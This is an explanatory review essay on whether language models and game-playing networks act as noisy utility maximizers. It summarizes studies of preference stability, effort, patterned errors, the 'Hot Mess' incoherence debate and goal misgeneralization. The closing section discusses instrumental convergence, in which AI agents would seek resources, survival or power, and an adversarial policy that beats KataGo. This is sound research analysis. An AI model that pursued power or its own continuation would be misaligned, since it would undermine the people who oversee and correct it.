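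The models did much worse when a third portfolio joined the menu. It had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, so it should have made no difference to the choice between them. If D is the change in the log-odds between the original two, the score for this test is

2 / (1 + e^|D|).

The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple. It ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

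The red and blue bus example shows that a utility maximizer can violate the independence condition. This violation is harder to reconcile with maximization. If a model almost never picks the inferior portfolio, the other two still share nearly all the probability, so a change in their odds means one has become more likely than before. That breaks regularity, which every random-utility model satisfies. If the odds between the two move from even to 15 to 1, for example, the favored portfolio becomes more likely unless the model picks the inferior one almost half the time.

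Rational inattention can also break regularity, as in the lift example, but only when the new option gives the agent a reason to gather information. A portfolio that is plainly worse than both alternatives gives the model no such reason.

However, the scores are hard to compare across models because they depend on how strongly each model responds to the portfolios. The table gives the results for the seven open-weight models. Its last column roughly converts the third-option score into percentage points of expected return. The conversion divides the change in log-odds that corresponds to the score by the log-odds that the model assigns to one point of return.

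| Model | Transitivity | Third-option score | Log-odds per point of return | Implied shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
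| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Gemma 4 has the lowest score, but it is the most stable model when measured in points of return. Llama 3.1 8B scores well largely because it barely distinguishes between the portfolios, so its odds can't change much. Converting scores to points of return is only approximate, because each score is an average over many menus. Even so, no model appears stable, since a shift of two to seven points is large when the returns range from 2% to 18%.

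Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences varies, which is noticeable only when the model is nearly indifferent. For example, when one portfolio is better by 5 points, Gemma 4 picks it 99.9% of the time, and a shift of 2.7 in log-odds against it lowers that rate only to 99.1%. When the portfolio is better by 0.3 points, the same shift lowers the rate from 61% to 9%.

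Labels also matter most when the options are close. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, most models strongly favored one letter. Qwen 3 8B's score on this test corresponds to odds of about 140 to 1. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because either answer leads to the same investment, but they also find the bias among nearly identical options, where it could outweigh a small real advantage.

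They then fitted a simple utility function, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. β was positive for all twelve models, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. With Qwen's β, a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation has higher utility than one with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation, while with Ministral's β it has lower utility. The function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected log-odds. Since those log-odds contain no sampling noise, the remaining variation is a fixed response to the prompts that the function doesn't capture.

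Training can bring a model much closer to a single utility function. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of β. When they used an earlier training objective that mainly rewarded the right log-odds in pairs, the intended function explained more than 99.7% of the variation, but the models' third-option scores were only 0.587 and 0.355. Adding penalties for label effects and for changes caused by a third option raised the scores to 0.800 and 0.948. So the network can represent something close to a logit maximizer of portfolio value, but an excellent fit on pairs doesn't ensure that it will behave like one on a larger menu.

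The models gave all of these answers as single tokens, without written reasoning. The sample also excludes the strongest current models, and GPT-4o, one of its proprietary models, dates from 2024. A model that first compared the portfolios in writing might identify the third one as irrelevant. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same preferences would persist after longer deliberation or appear outside investment choices.

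### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good work

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

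Three other language models judged each pair of texts, in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Offering a preferred outcome also produced no better work than offering nothing.

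The tasks left room for better work, and the judges could detect it. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain appeal to make an effort, the text won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. These texts were longer in most tasks, and the essays contained more in-depth arguments. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", gave a win rate of 61.2%.

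A defender of noisy maximization could reply that the models didn't believe the offer. Let q be the probability a model gives to the sponsor being real, and let Δp be how much extra effort would raise its chance of winning. If the two outcomes have utilities u₁ and u₂, the reason to work harder for the first is only

q · Δp · (u₁ − u₂).

If q is 0.01, Δp is 0.2 and the utility difference is 1, their product is 0.002. At a temperature of 0.1, the logit rule would then choose the extra effort 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference too small for any experiment of this size to detect. The earlier questions about outcomes were equally hypothetical, but the models only had to rank the outcomes, so they didn't need to believe that their answers would have any effect.

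Zhou and Ackerman also found evidence that the models didn't completely disbelieve the sponsor's offer. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts from the same competition with no sponsor, so the models didn't simply ignore the stated consequences. However, the researchers deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. A learned reaction to harmful wording could make the texts worse even if the models didn't believe the offer at all.

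Another possible reply, that a model loses no utility by exerting effort, would explain only some of these results. Saving lives in a less favored group is presumably still better than nothing, so such a maximizer would do its best for either group and do worse only when success caused harm, as the models did. But the prompts used to test an appeal for effort promised funding for treatment at a children's hospital with or without the appeal. The maximizer should therefore have been trying its hardest already, and the appeal shouldn't have improved its work nearly as much as it improved the models' work. If it believed the prompts, it should also have written better for a valued outcome than for none.

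The result shows that a ranking fitted to stated choices can predict those choices very well and still be useless for predicting how well a model performs a task. It doesn't show that the models lack utility functions, because the disbelief reply seems plausible. The models may instead have been maximizing something closer to compliance with the user's instructions, which would explain why the appeals worked and the sponsor didn't. That hypothesis would need an independent test.

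An experimenter could make the offers credible and check beforehand that the model expects to receive the promised reward. A more direct test would let the model bring about the outcome itself. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and others (2026) came closer to this. They found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Perhaps fitted preferences predict behavior when the behavior is itself a choice between the ranked options, and do so much less when a promised reward is all that connects the behavior to those options.

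### From questionnaires to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, make a comparison that doesn't depend on a promised reward for good work. They fitted the same form of utility function to a model's answers on fifteen questionnaires and to its moves in three games. If X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment, the utility is proportional to

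θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env·E.

The parameter θ_a measures altruism, from 0, where only the model's own earnings count, to 1, where only its partner's do. The other parameters set the weights on money, equality and the environment.

Each game lasts one to five rounds, and in each round the model chooses a number from 0 to 10. In a public goods game, it decides how many tokens to contribute to a fund that benefits both players. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little. In a resource game, they decide how much to take from a shared stock that can collapse. The other player is a program that follows a fixed rule stated in the prompt. Most of the questionnaires are standard tasks from behavioral economics, such as dividing money between oneself and a passive recipient or donating some to an environmental cause.

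The study tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. When the models had no instructions about what to value, their questionnaire answers and their choices in the games implied very different weights. On the questionnaires, all three valued their own and the recipient's money about equally, with θ_a near 0.5, and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, θ_a was close to zero and the environment's weight was much lower.

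This difference can reverse a choice. Suppose each token that the model contributes in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to it and gives 0.8 to its partner. Ignoring equality and the environment, contributing one token changes the model's utility in proportion to

−0.4(1 − θ_a) + 0.8θ_a.

This is positive when θ_a is above 1/3. At the questionnaire value of 0.5, the model should contribute everything it has, but at the game value of zero it should contribute nothing.

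Poor planning can't explain the whole gap. Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire results to predict play in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted.

A defender of a single utility could say that the questionnaires and games involve different outcomes. The questionnaires describe a passive recipient, while the partner in the games follows a disclosed rule, and a model's utility might give weight to one and not the other. Money for an environmental organization also differs from an environmental score in a game. These distinctions are reasonable, but the defender has to make them before seeing the results.

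The researchers' own aim is to separate what a model values from how it chooses. Alongside the utilities, they therefore estimate five behavioral parameters:

- a discount on future gains
- how often the model considers only the current round
- precision, which is the inverse of the temperature in the logit rule
- a tendency to repeat or avoid its previous action
- a rate of lapses, in which every action is equally likely

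The first two are bounded-rationality limits, and the tendency to repeat an action resembles a habit. Precision and lapses are noise, although lapses don't follow the logit rule. The full description therefore combines the three accounts, so its success wouldn't be evidence for noisy maximization alone.

Suppose the delivery robot's left corridor has 0.02 more utility than the right, and the robot's temperature is 0.1. The logit rule then sends it left 55% of the time. With a repetition bonus of 1 in log-odds and a 10% lapse rate, it goes left 74% of the time after a trip left, but only 33% of the time after a trip right. An observer who left out the repetition bonus could easily see the robot keep going right and conclude that it preferred the right corridor.

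Abels and colleagues tested the description on scenarios that they had not used for fitting. They gave the models 23 different sets of priorities in words, such as caring only about the environment or valuing both players' earnings equally. The full description predicted held-out choices better than versions in which the models' preferences exactly matched their instructions, whether those versions had all the behavioral parameters fitted or only precision. It also predicted them better than a version with freely fitted preferences but optimal planning and almost no noise.

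These comparisons show that both the preferences and the behavioral parameters matter, but not how much each behavioral parameter adds, because the researchers didn't remove the parameters one at a time. They also didn't test the version most relevant here, the plain noisy maximizer, which has freely fitted preferences, full planning and only logit noise. It might predict almost as well as the full description, or the repetition and planning parameters might account for most of the improvement.

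The result most favorable to stable preferences comes from Abels and colleagues, who used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a planner that maximizes the instructed priorities almost without error. The transferred parameters predicted the model's actual choice more often than the planner did in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. They did slightly worse in a few, such as predicting Muse's play in the public goods game from its play in the resource game.

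The transferred parameters also always gave higher probability to the models' choices, but this is less impressive. A planner that almost never errs gives nearly zero probability to every action except the one it ranks highest, so its score drops sharply whenever a model chooses another action. Accuracy is the fairer comparison, and the advantage in accuracy is modest in some cases. The instructions also stayed the same from game to game, so part of what transferred may be a consistent reading of the prompt. Models without instructions showed near-zero altruism in all three games, which suggests some stability that doesn't come from the instructions, but the weight they gave to the environment varied from game to game.

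Even when models were told what to value, a fitted weight could depend heavily on the game. With a prompt to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game, and 0.423 in the resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game. That game may also measure this weight poorly, because exploiting the stock less can both protect it and raise the player's own earnings. A resource game in which protecting the stock always cost the player money would help separate these explanations.

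## Whether departures from the best action are random or patterned

Abels and colleagues describe language models as tending to repeat their previous action when playing games. A noisy maximizer has no such tendency, because its errors have no pattern. But it is hard to tell whether errors have a pattern, since a mistake can look random if nobody recorded what it depended on.

### Sampling, wording and training runs

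A network may behave differently on two occasions because it samples its output at random, because the wording or situation has changed, or because the second network is a separately trained copy. A language model with its sampling temperature set to zero always produces the most probable next token.

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and its instructions come in two equally common wordings. It takes the spare battery 90% of the time under one wording and 10% of the time under the other. An observer who ignores the wording sees it take the battery half the time, as if it were flipping a coin. If we score each trip 1 when the robot takes the battery and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the score is

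average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where p is the probability of taking the battery under each wording. The first term is 0.09 and comes from sampling. The second is 0.16 and comes from the wording. So 64% of the variation is predictable for anyone who reads the instructions.

At a sampling temperature of zero, the robot always takes the battery under one wording and never under the other. The sampling term falls to zero, but the wording term rises to 0.25, so the robot's behavior varies as much as before. Apart from rare numerical differences between runs on the same hardware, any errors that remain at temperature zero are not sampling noise.

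Setting the temperature to zero can make an occasional error permanent. If the model gives a probability of 40% to the only phrase for leaving the battery and 30% to each of two phrases for taking it, it wrongly leaves the battery 40% of the time when it samples and every time at temperature zero.

Training runs differ in things like the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two separately trained copies of the robot might settle on different usual corridors for no reason related to deliveries. An observer can't predict which corridor a new copy will prefer, but can easily predict what it will do after watching it make a few trips. Whether a policy is a noisy maximizer is a question about one copy, so a habit that arose by chance in training still counts as a pattern.

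### How much error is inconsistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. Statisticians usually estimate both by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and ran it at least 30 times on each question. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

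In their coding experiment, a program runs tests that each attempt either passes or fails. If a model passes a test in a share p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance share is then p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or p. Over many tests, the variance share is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the model has just failed.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. In every setting, the variance share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

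Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more than the median amount of reasoning had a much higher variance share than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. But asking a model to reason for longer slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also lowered it, because averaging divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged.

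Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy general-knowledge questions and a higher one on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so the variance share rose. They conclude that advanced systems that fail at complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, not in pursuit of a stable goal.

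### What critics made of it

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that "incoherence" normally means something quite different from the share of error due to variance. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is so small that the model could still pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent under the paper's measure. He also pointed out that consistent errors may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

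Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a model with mostly inconsistent errors would be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. He accepted the point about the broken model. He also apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised to clarify that the measure concerns only the makeup of the error. Another team member called the word "coherence" confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

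They still disagreed about how model size affects consistency. RobertM thought most of the experiments showed that consistency stayed the same or improved in larger models. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three main comparisons showed inconsistency clearly rising with intelligence. But neither comparison is much evidence about large language models. One was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The other used the small networks that imitate an algorithm.

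The finding that errors vary more after longer reasoning is stronger, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for it. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whoever was reasoning, so the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. This explanation seems plausible, but it doesn't dispute the finding itself.

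One commenter on RobertM's post defended the measure as evidence about goals, arguing that a very capable system with a wrong goal would usually know which action serves that goal and would take it every time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system isn't like this. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the system is a noisy maximizer of the right goal.

### Why variance isn't evidence of noisy maximization

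These experiments measure bias and variance relative to the task's correct answer, whereas a noisy maximizer's errors are departures from what its own utility function ranks highest. Suppose a task requires a robot to deliver to the north dock, but the robot's utility function values a delivery to either dock equally. If the robot chooses by coin flip, it fails half the time and its variance share is 50%, even though it never makes a mistake by its own utility function. A robot that prefers the south dock and always goes there is also a perfect maximizer, but its variance share is zero.

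If a model has only two actions and follows the logit rule with the task's score as its utility, it must choose the correct action more than half the time on every question, so its variance share must exceed 50%. A share of 50% or less would refute the claim that the model follows this rule with this utility, but a higher share wouldn't confirm it, because many other policies also succeed more often than they fail.

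Variance may also have causes an observer could predict. If the robot leaves the battery behind whenever the shelf is on its left, and this happens on 45% of long routes, its variance share is 55% when nobody records where the shelf is. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each, so their variance includes any effect of the examples. In the experiment with small networks, they set the sampling temperature to zero and varied the starting point, so all of the variance comes from where the network starts, not from sampling noise.

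Another commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to mix moves unpredictably, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock soon loses. A measure that allows only one correct move would count a perfect player's variation from game to game as inconsistency.

### Mistakes that recur

A simple test for patterned errors is to run a model again and see whether it repeats its mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models had to follow paths in pictures and report a sequence of eight colors. Each model was run three times on each of 300 images. When two runs of a model failed on the same image, their wrong sequences matched 42% of the time for Kimi K3 and 74% for GLM-4.6V, with the other four models in between. Independent random errors would almost never match, because there are so many possible wrong sequences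 of eight colors.

Noisy maximization could explain some repeated errors. Some wrong sequences are nearly right, for example because they differ from the correct one only where two paths cross. If the model's utility ranks such a sequence second, random noise will often lead to it. But the correct sequence should still be the model's most common answer for each image. If the model gives the same wrong answer in most runs, either its utility doesn't rank the correct answer highest or something in the image misleads it. Three runs per image are too few to check this for individual images.

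Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software, also repeat their mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks each and counted the tasks on which a model reliably produced the same kind of wrong fix. Llama 4 did this on 33 tasks and GPT-5 on 19, and at least three of the four models did it on seven tasks. Claude consistently solved 27 tasks. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain why several models misread the same task, so something in the task or in the models' training data probably causes the error.

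*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents that take similar steps in every run are usually more accurate, but not on hard questions. In 61 cases, a model worked through a hard question in at most two different ways across its runs, and the scoring program marked 52 of these cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "and" in place of "&", which leaves roughly 36 real errors. The error rate is high partly because the researchers defined hard questions as those that models mostly got wrong, but the models still behaved very regularly when they made these errors.

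Other failures do look like sampling noise. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A lack of ability can't explain why the outcome changed, and the paper argues that random sampling at each step sends an agent off the usual route to a solution. So language models make both random and patterned errors, and the mix depends on the task.

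### Plans and stored rules inside game-playing networks

Researchers can also look inside a network to find out why it departs from the best action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning helps because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

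They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the network's future behavior from its internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether and in which direction a box would later leave that square. Another did the same for the player's movements. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to work out the solution by itself, and the probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

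The combined predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network's internal activity first showed a short, blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Altering these internal plans changed the network's behavior to match, which shows that they influence its moves.

This is good evidence that training on reward can produce planning, and it counts against the idea that such networks contain only stored responses. It doesn't show that the network has a single utility function, since the network has played only one game with one objective.

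In chess, Jenner and others (2024) showed that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

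A network that looks ahead may still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each of its 15 layers. In many chess puzzles with one clearly winning move, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favored that move but the final output favored another. Using the same strict criteria for both groups, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

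The network's look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. Its activity still represented future moves of the winning line, and these representations still affected its output. Once the researchers played the correct first move for it, the network gave each of its remaining moves in the winning line a probability above 50%. But its later layers increasingly favored safe moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity so that it favored safe moves less, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

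Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. If we treat the estimate as the network's utility, the network chose a lower-utility move in nearly all of these puzzles. These departures are systematic rather than sampling noise, because the researchers always took the network's top move. Whether the solution involves a sacrifice helps predict when the departures occur.

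That comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because it has only one pass to pick a move directly, whereas estimating the chance of winning after each move means running it again on each new position. A defender of bounded rationality could add that caution is a sensible rule for a player whose calculations are sometimes wrong. This may explain why training produced the preference for safe moves. But the network's training target, which comes from a search through possible continuations, would have put almost all its weight on the solution in these puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues regard the errors as failures of the network and not of its objective. Leela seems to combine planning with stored rules, and in these positions the rules determine its choice.

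Other networks may rely almost entirely on stored rules. Nikankin and others (2025) found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of simple heuristics, each responding to a particular pattern in the numbers. These heuristics explain most of the correct answers without a general method of addition or subtraction. The models' errors should therefore occur where few of the heuristics apply.

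### A moved coin and a surrounded group

Some patterns appear only when the situation differs from training. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, an agent learned to play a platform game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that these failures are highly consistent, so nearly all the error would count as bias.

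The agent could be maximizing a utility function that values reaching the end of the level, or following a rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles". Both descriptions fit what it did. An experimenter could distinguish them with a level where the only route to the end starts by going left. An agent that values reaching the end should go left if it can plan the route, while one that follows the rule would keep moving right.

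Go programs have a similar weakness. Wang, Gleave and others (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The opponent played Go badly by normal standards but won more than 97% of its games. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Human experts could learn the strategy and win without a computer's help.

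KataGo searches through possible moves before it plays, but this did not prevent the error. Its network had probably seen few such rings in training and misjudged them, and the search relied on those judgments. Random errors are unlikely to produce this result, since an opponent can't plan around mistakes it can't predict. The example supports the view that KataGo relies on stored evaluations that work in familiar positions and fail in unusual ones. It also fits bounded rationality if we count training experience as a limited resource.

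### Randomness over whole policies

A defender of noisy maximization can account for recurring errors by changing where the model puts the randomness. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposed this for models of human behavior. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit rule to whole sequences of actions, so the probability of a sequence τ is proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is the person's total reward from the sequence and β is the inverse temperature. In this model, earlier actions don't help predict the next one once we know the current situation.

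In one example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Most people would predict route A on the fifth day, but Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

The Boltzmann policy distribution applies the same formula to policies. The probability of a policy π is proportional to

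exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The model treats a person as having drawn one policy from this distribution and then kept to it. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each action now tells an observer something about which policy the person has.

Suppose our robot can have only two policies. One takes the right corridor, which is better, 90% of the time, and the other takes the left corridor 90% of the time. Let βJ be higher for the first by log 9, so that it is nine times as likely as the second. Before any trips, the chance that the robot goes left is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A logit rule that started at 18% would stay there, but here each trip to the left multiplies the odds of the left-going policy by nine. After one such trip the two policies are equally likely, and the chance of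 going left again is 50%. It is 82% after two trips to the left and almost 90% after four.

The model also predicts that bad habits will be rarer the more reward they lose in total. Suppose a habit loses 0.02 in reward each time a certain situation comes up, β is 10, and we ignore the discount on later rewards. If the situation comes up once, a policy with the habit is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, times as likely as the same policy without it. If it comes up 20 times, the figure is e^(−4), or about 0.02.

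There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a situation and a set of random numbers and outputs the probability of each action. Each set of random numbers corresponds to a different policy. They rewarded the network for producing policies that were successful and varied. They then sampled 50,000 policies and trained another network to predict a player's next action from the actions so far.

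"The Boltzmann Policy Distribution: Accounting for Systematic Suboptimality in Human Models" tested models of human behavior on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings were about three minutes each and covered three kitchens. In every kitchen, Boltzmann rationality and a policy trained to play as well as possible both predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a model trained on many other recordings of human play, although it had seen no human data before each test. Sometimes a player repeatedly took the same poor action in the same situation. The Boltzmann policy distribution adjusted to this, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different action.

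The comparison may be unfair to Boltzmann rationality because Laidlaw and Dragan set the temperature to 0.1 in both models instead of fitting it to the players' choices. At a high enough temperature, the Boltzmann model gives every action equal probability, so a fitted version would do at least as well as random guessing, though it still couldn't learn from a player's repeated mistakes. The new model's advantage also depends on an assumption about how random individual policies are. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a setting that favors policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation, because earlier actions are then more informative.

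Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, suggested a smaller change, letting the temperature vary with the situation. That could explain why people make more errors in some places than in others, but not why a person who has taken the wrong route once is likely to take it again. Lerner did not complete the planned experiments.

The Boltzmann policy distribution allows a single agent's errors to have a pattern. A utility function and one temperature still determine how likely each departure is, but the random draw happens once for each agent. For a neural network, that draw would most naturally correspond to the training run. Researchers could test this by training many copies of a network from different random starting weights. If the model is right, the copies should have different bad habits, and the habits that lose the most reward should be the rarest. Nearly all the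 copies might instead share a habit that loses a lot of reward, as might happen with Leela's tendency to avoid sacrificing pieces. A random draw of policies would not explain that result, and we would have to look for the cause in the training data or the network's design.

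## What each account predicts when one option is slightly better for instrumental reasons

If we know that the delivery robot values only on-time arrivals, we can work out what a spare battery is worth to it. We usually don't know what a trained policy values, if it values anything. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources, continued operation and unchanged goals, help with almost any goal, so not knowing the goal matters less. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence and inferred from it that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. If he is right, instrumental margins should appear in many decisions. But many of those margins may be small, and how a policy responds to a small margin depends on how it chooses.

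### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

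The margin that matters for a choice is therefore the resource's benefit minus whatever is lost in getting it. If the battery alone raises the robot's chance of arriving on time by 0.03 and the detour lowers it by 0.01, the margin is 0.02. Even a very useful resource can have a tiny or negative margin.

Gallow asks how often an agent would choose the instrumentally better option if we knew nothing about its goals. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance. If it makes only one decision, it is equally likely to prefer act A to act B or B to A. This is because every set of desires that favors A has a mirror image, with each desire reflected around the average, that favors B just as strongly.

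With three or more acts, he finds a modest bias toward acts that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over several outcomes, so its expected utility tends to fall in the middle, while an act with a certain outcome is more often the best or the worst. In one of his examples, the three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% probability of being the best. It isn't obvious that this bias favors gathering resources or improving one's own abilities, since an agent may be unable to predict what it would do afterwards.

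The bias is stronger when an act leads to further choices. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, the agent sees a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. If there are ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favorite, so the agent waits 90% of the time. This bias toward keeping choices open can favor risking death. Gallow changes the game so that the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible futures. Gallow also warns that an act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

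Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He also assumes expected-utility maximizers with random goals, and he treats an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation offers everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. This is compatible with Gallow's even odds, which concern acts with no later choices. Survival usually offers everything that not surviving does and more, because an agent that survives can do nothing, and things then go roughly as they would have gone without it.

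However, an extra option often adds very little. Suppose an agent can pick one of n outcomes, and we draw the utility of each outcome at random between 0 and 1. The best outcome has an average utility of n/(n + 1). A second option raises this from 0.5 to 0.67, but an eleventh raises it only from 0.909 to 0.917. In ten cases out of eleven, the eleventh option isn't the agent's favorite, so it adds nothing.

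Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict them all. We can see why with four outcomes. Let the agent either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The expected utility of each kind of control depends on how demanding the agent is:

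| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are perfect, one is worthless | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is perfect, three are worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which option an agent will treat as more powerful unless we know something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

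Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is close to ideal for any goal, so it can be much better than an ordinary situation. If AI agents instead live among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for complete control, he expects the thesis to predict relatively little about their behavior.

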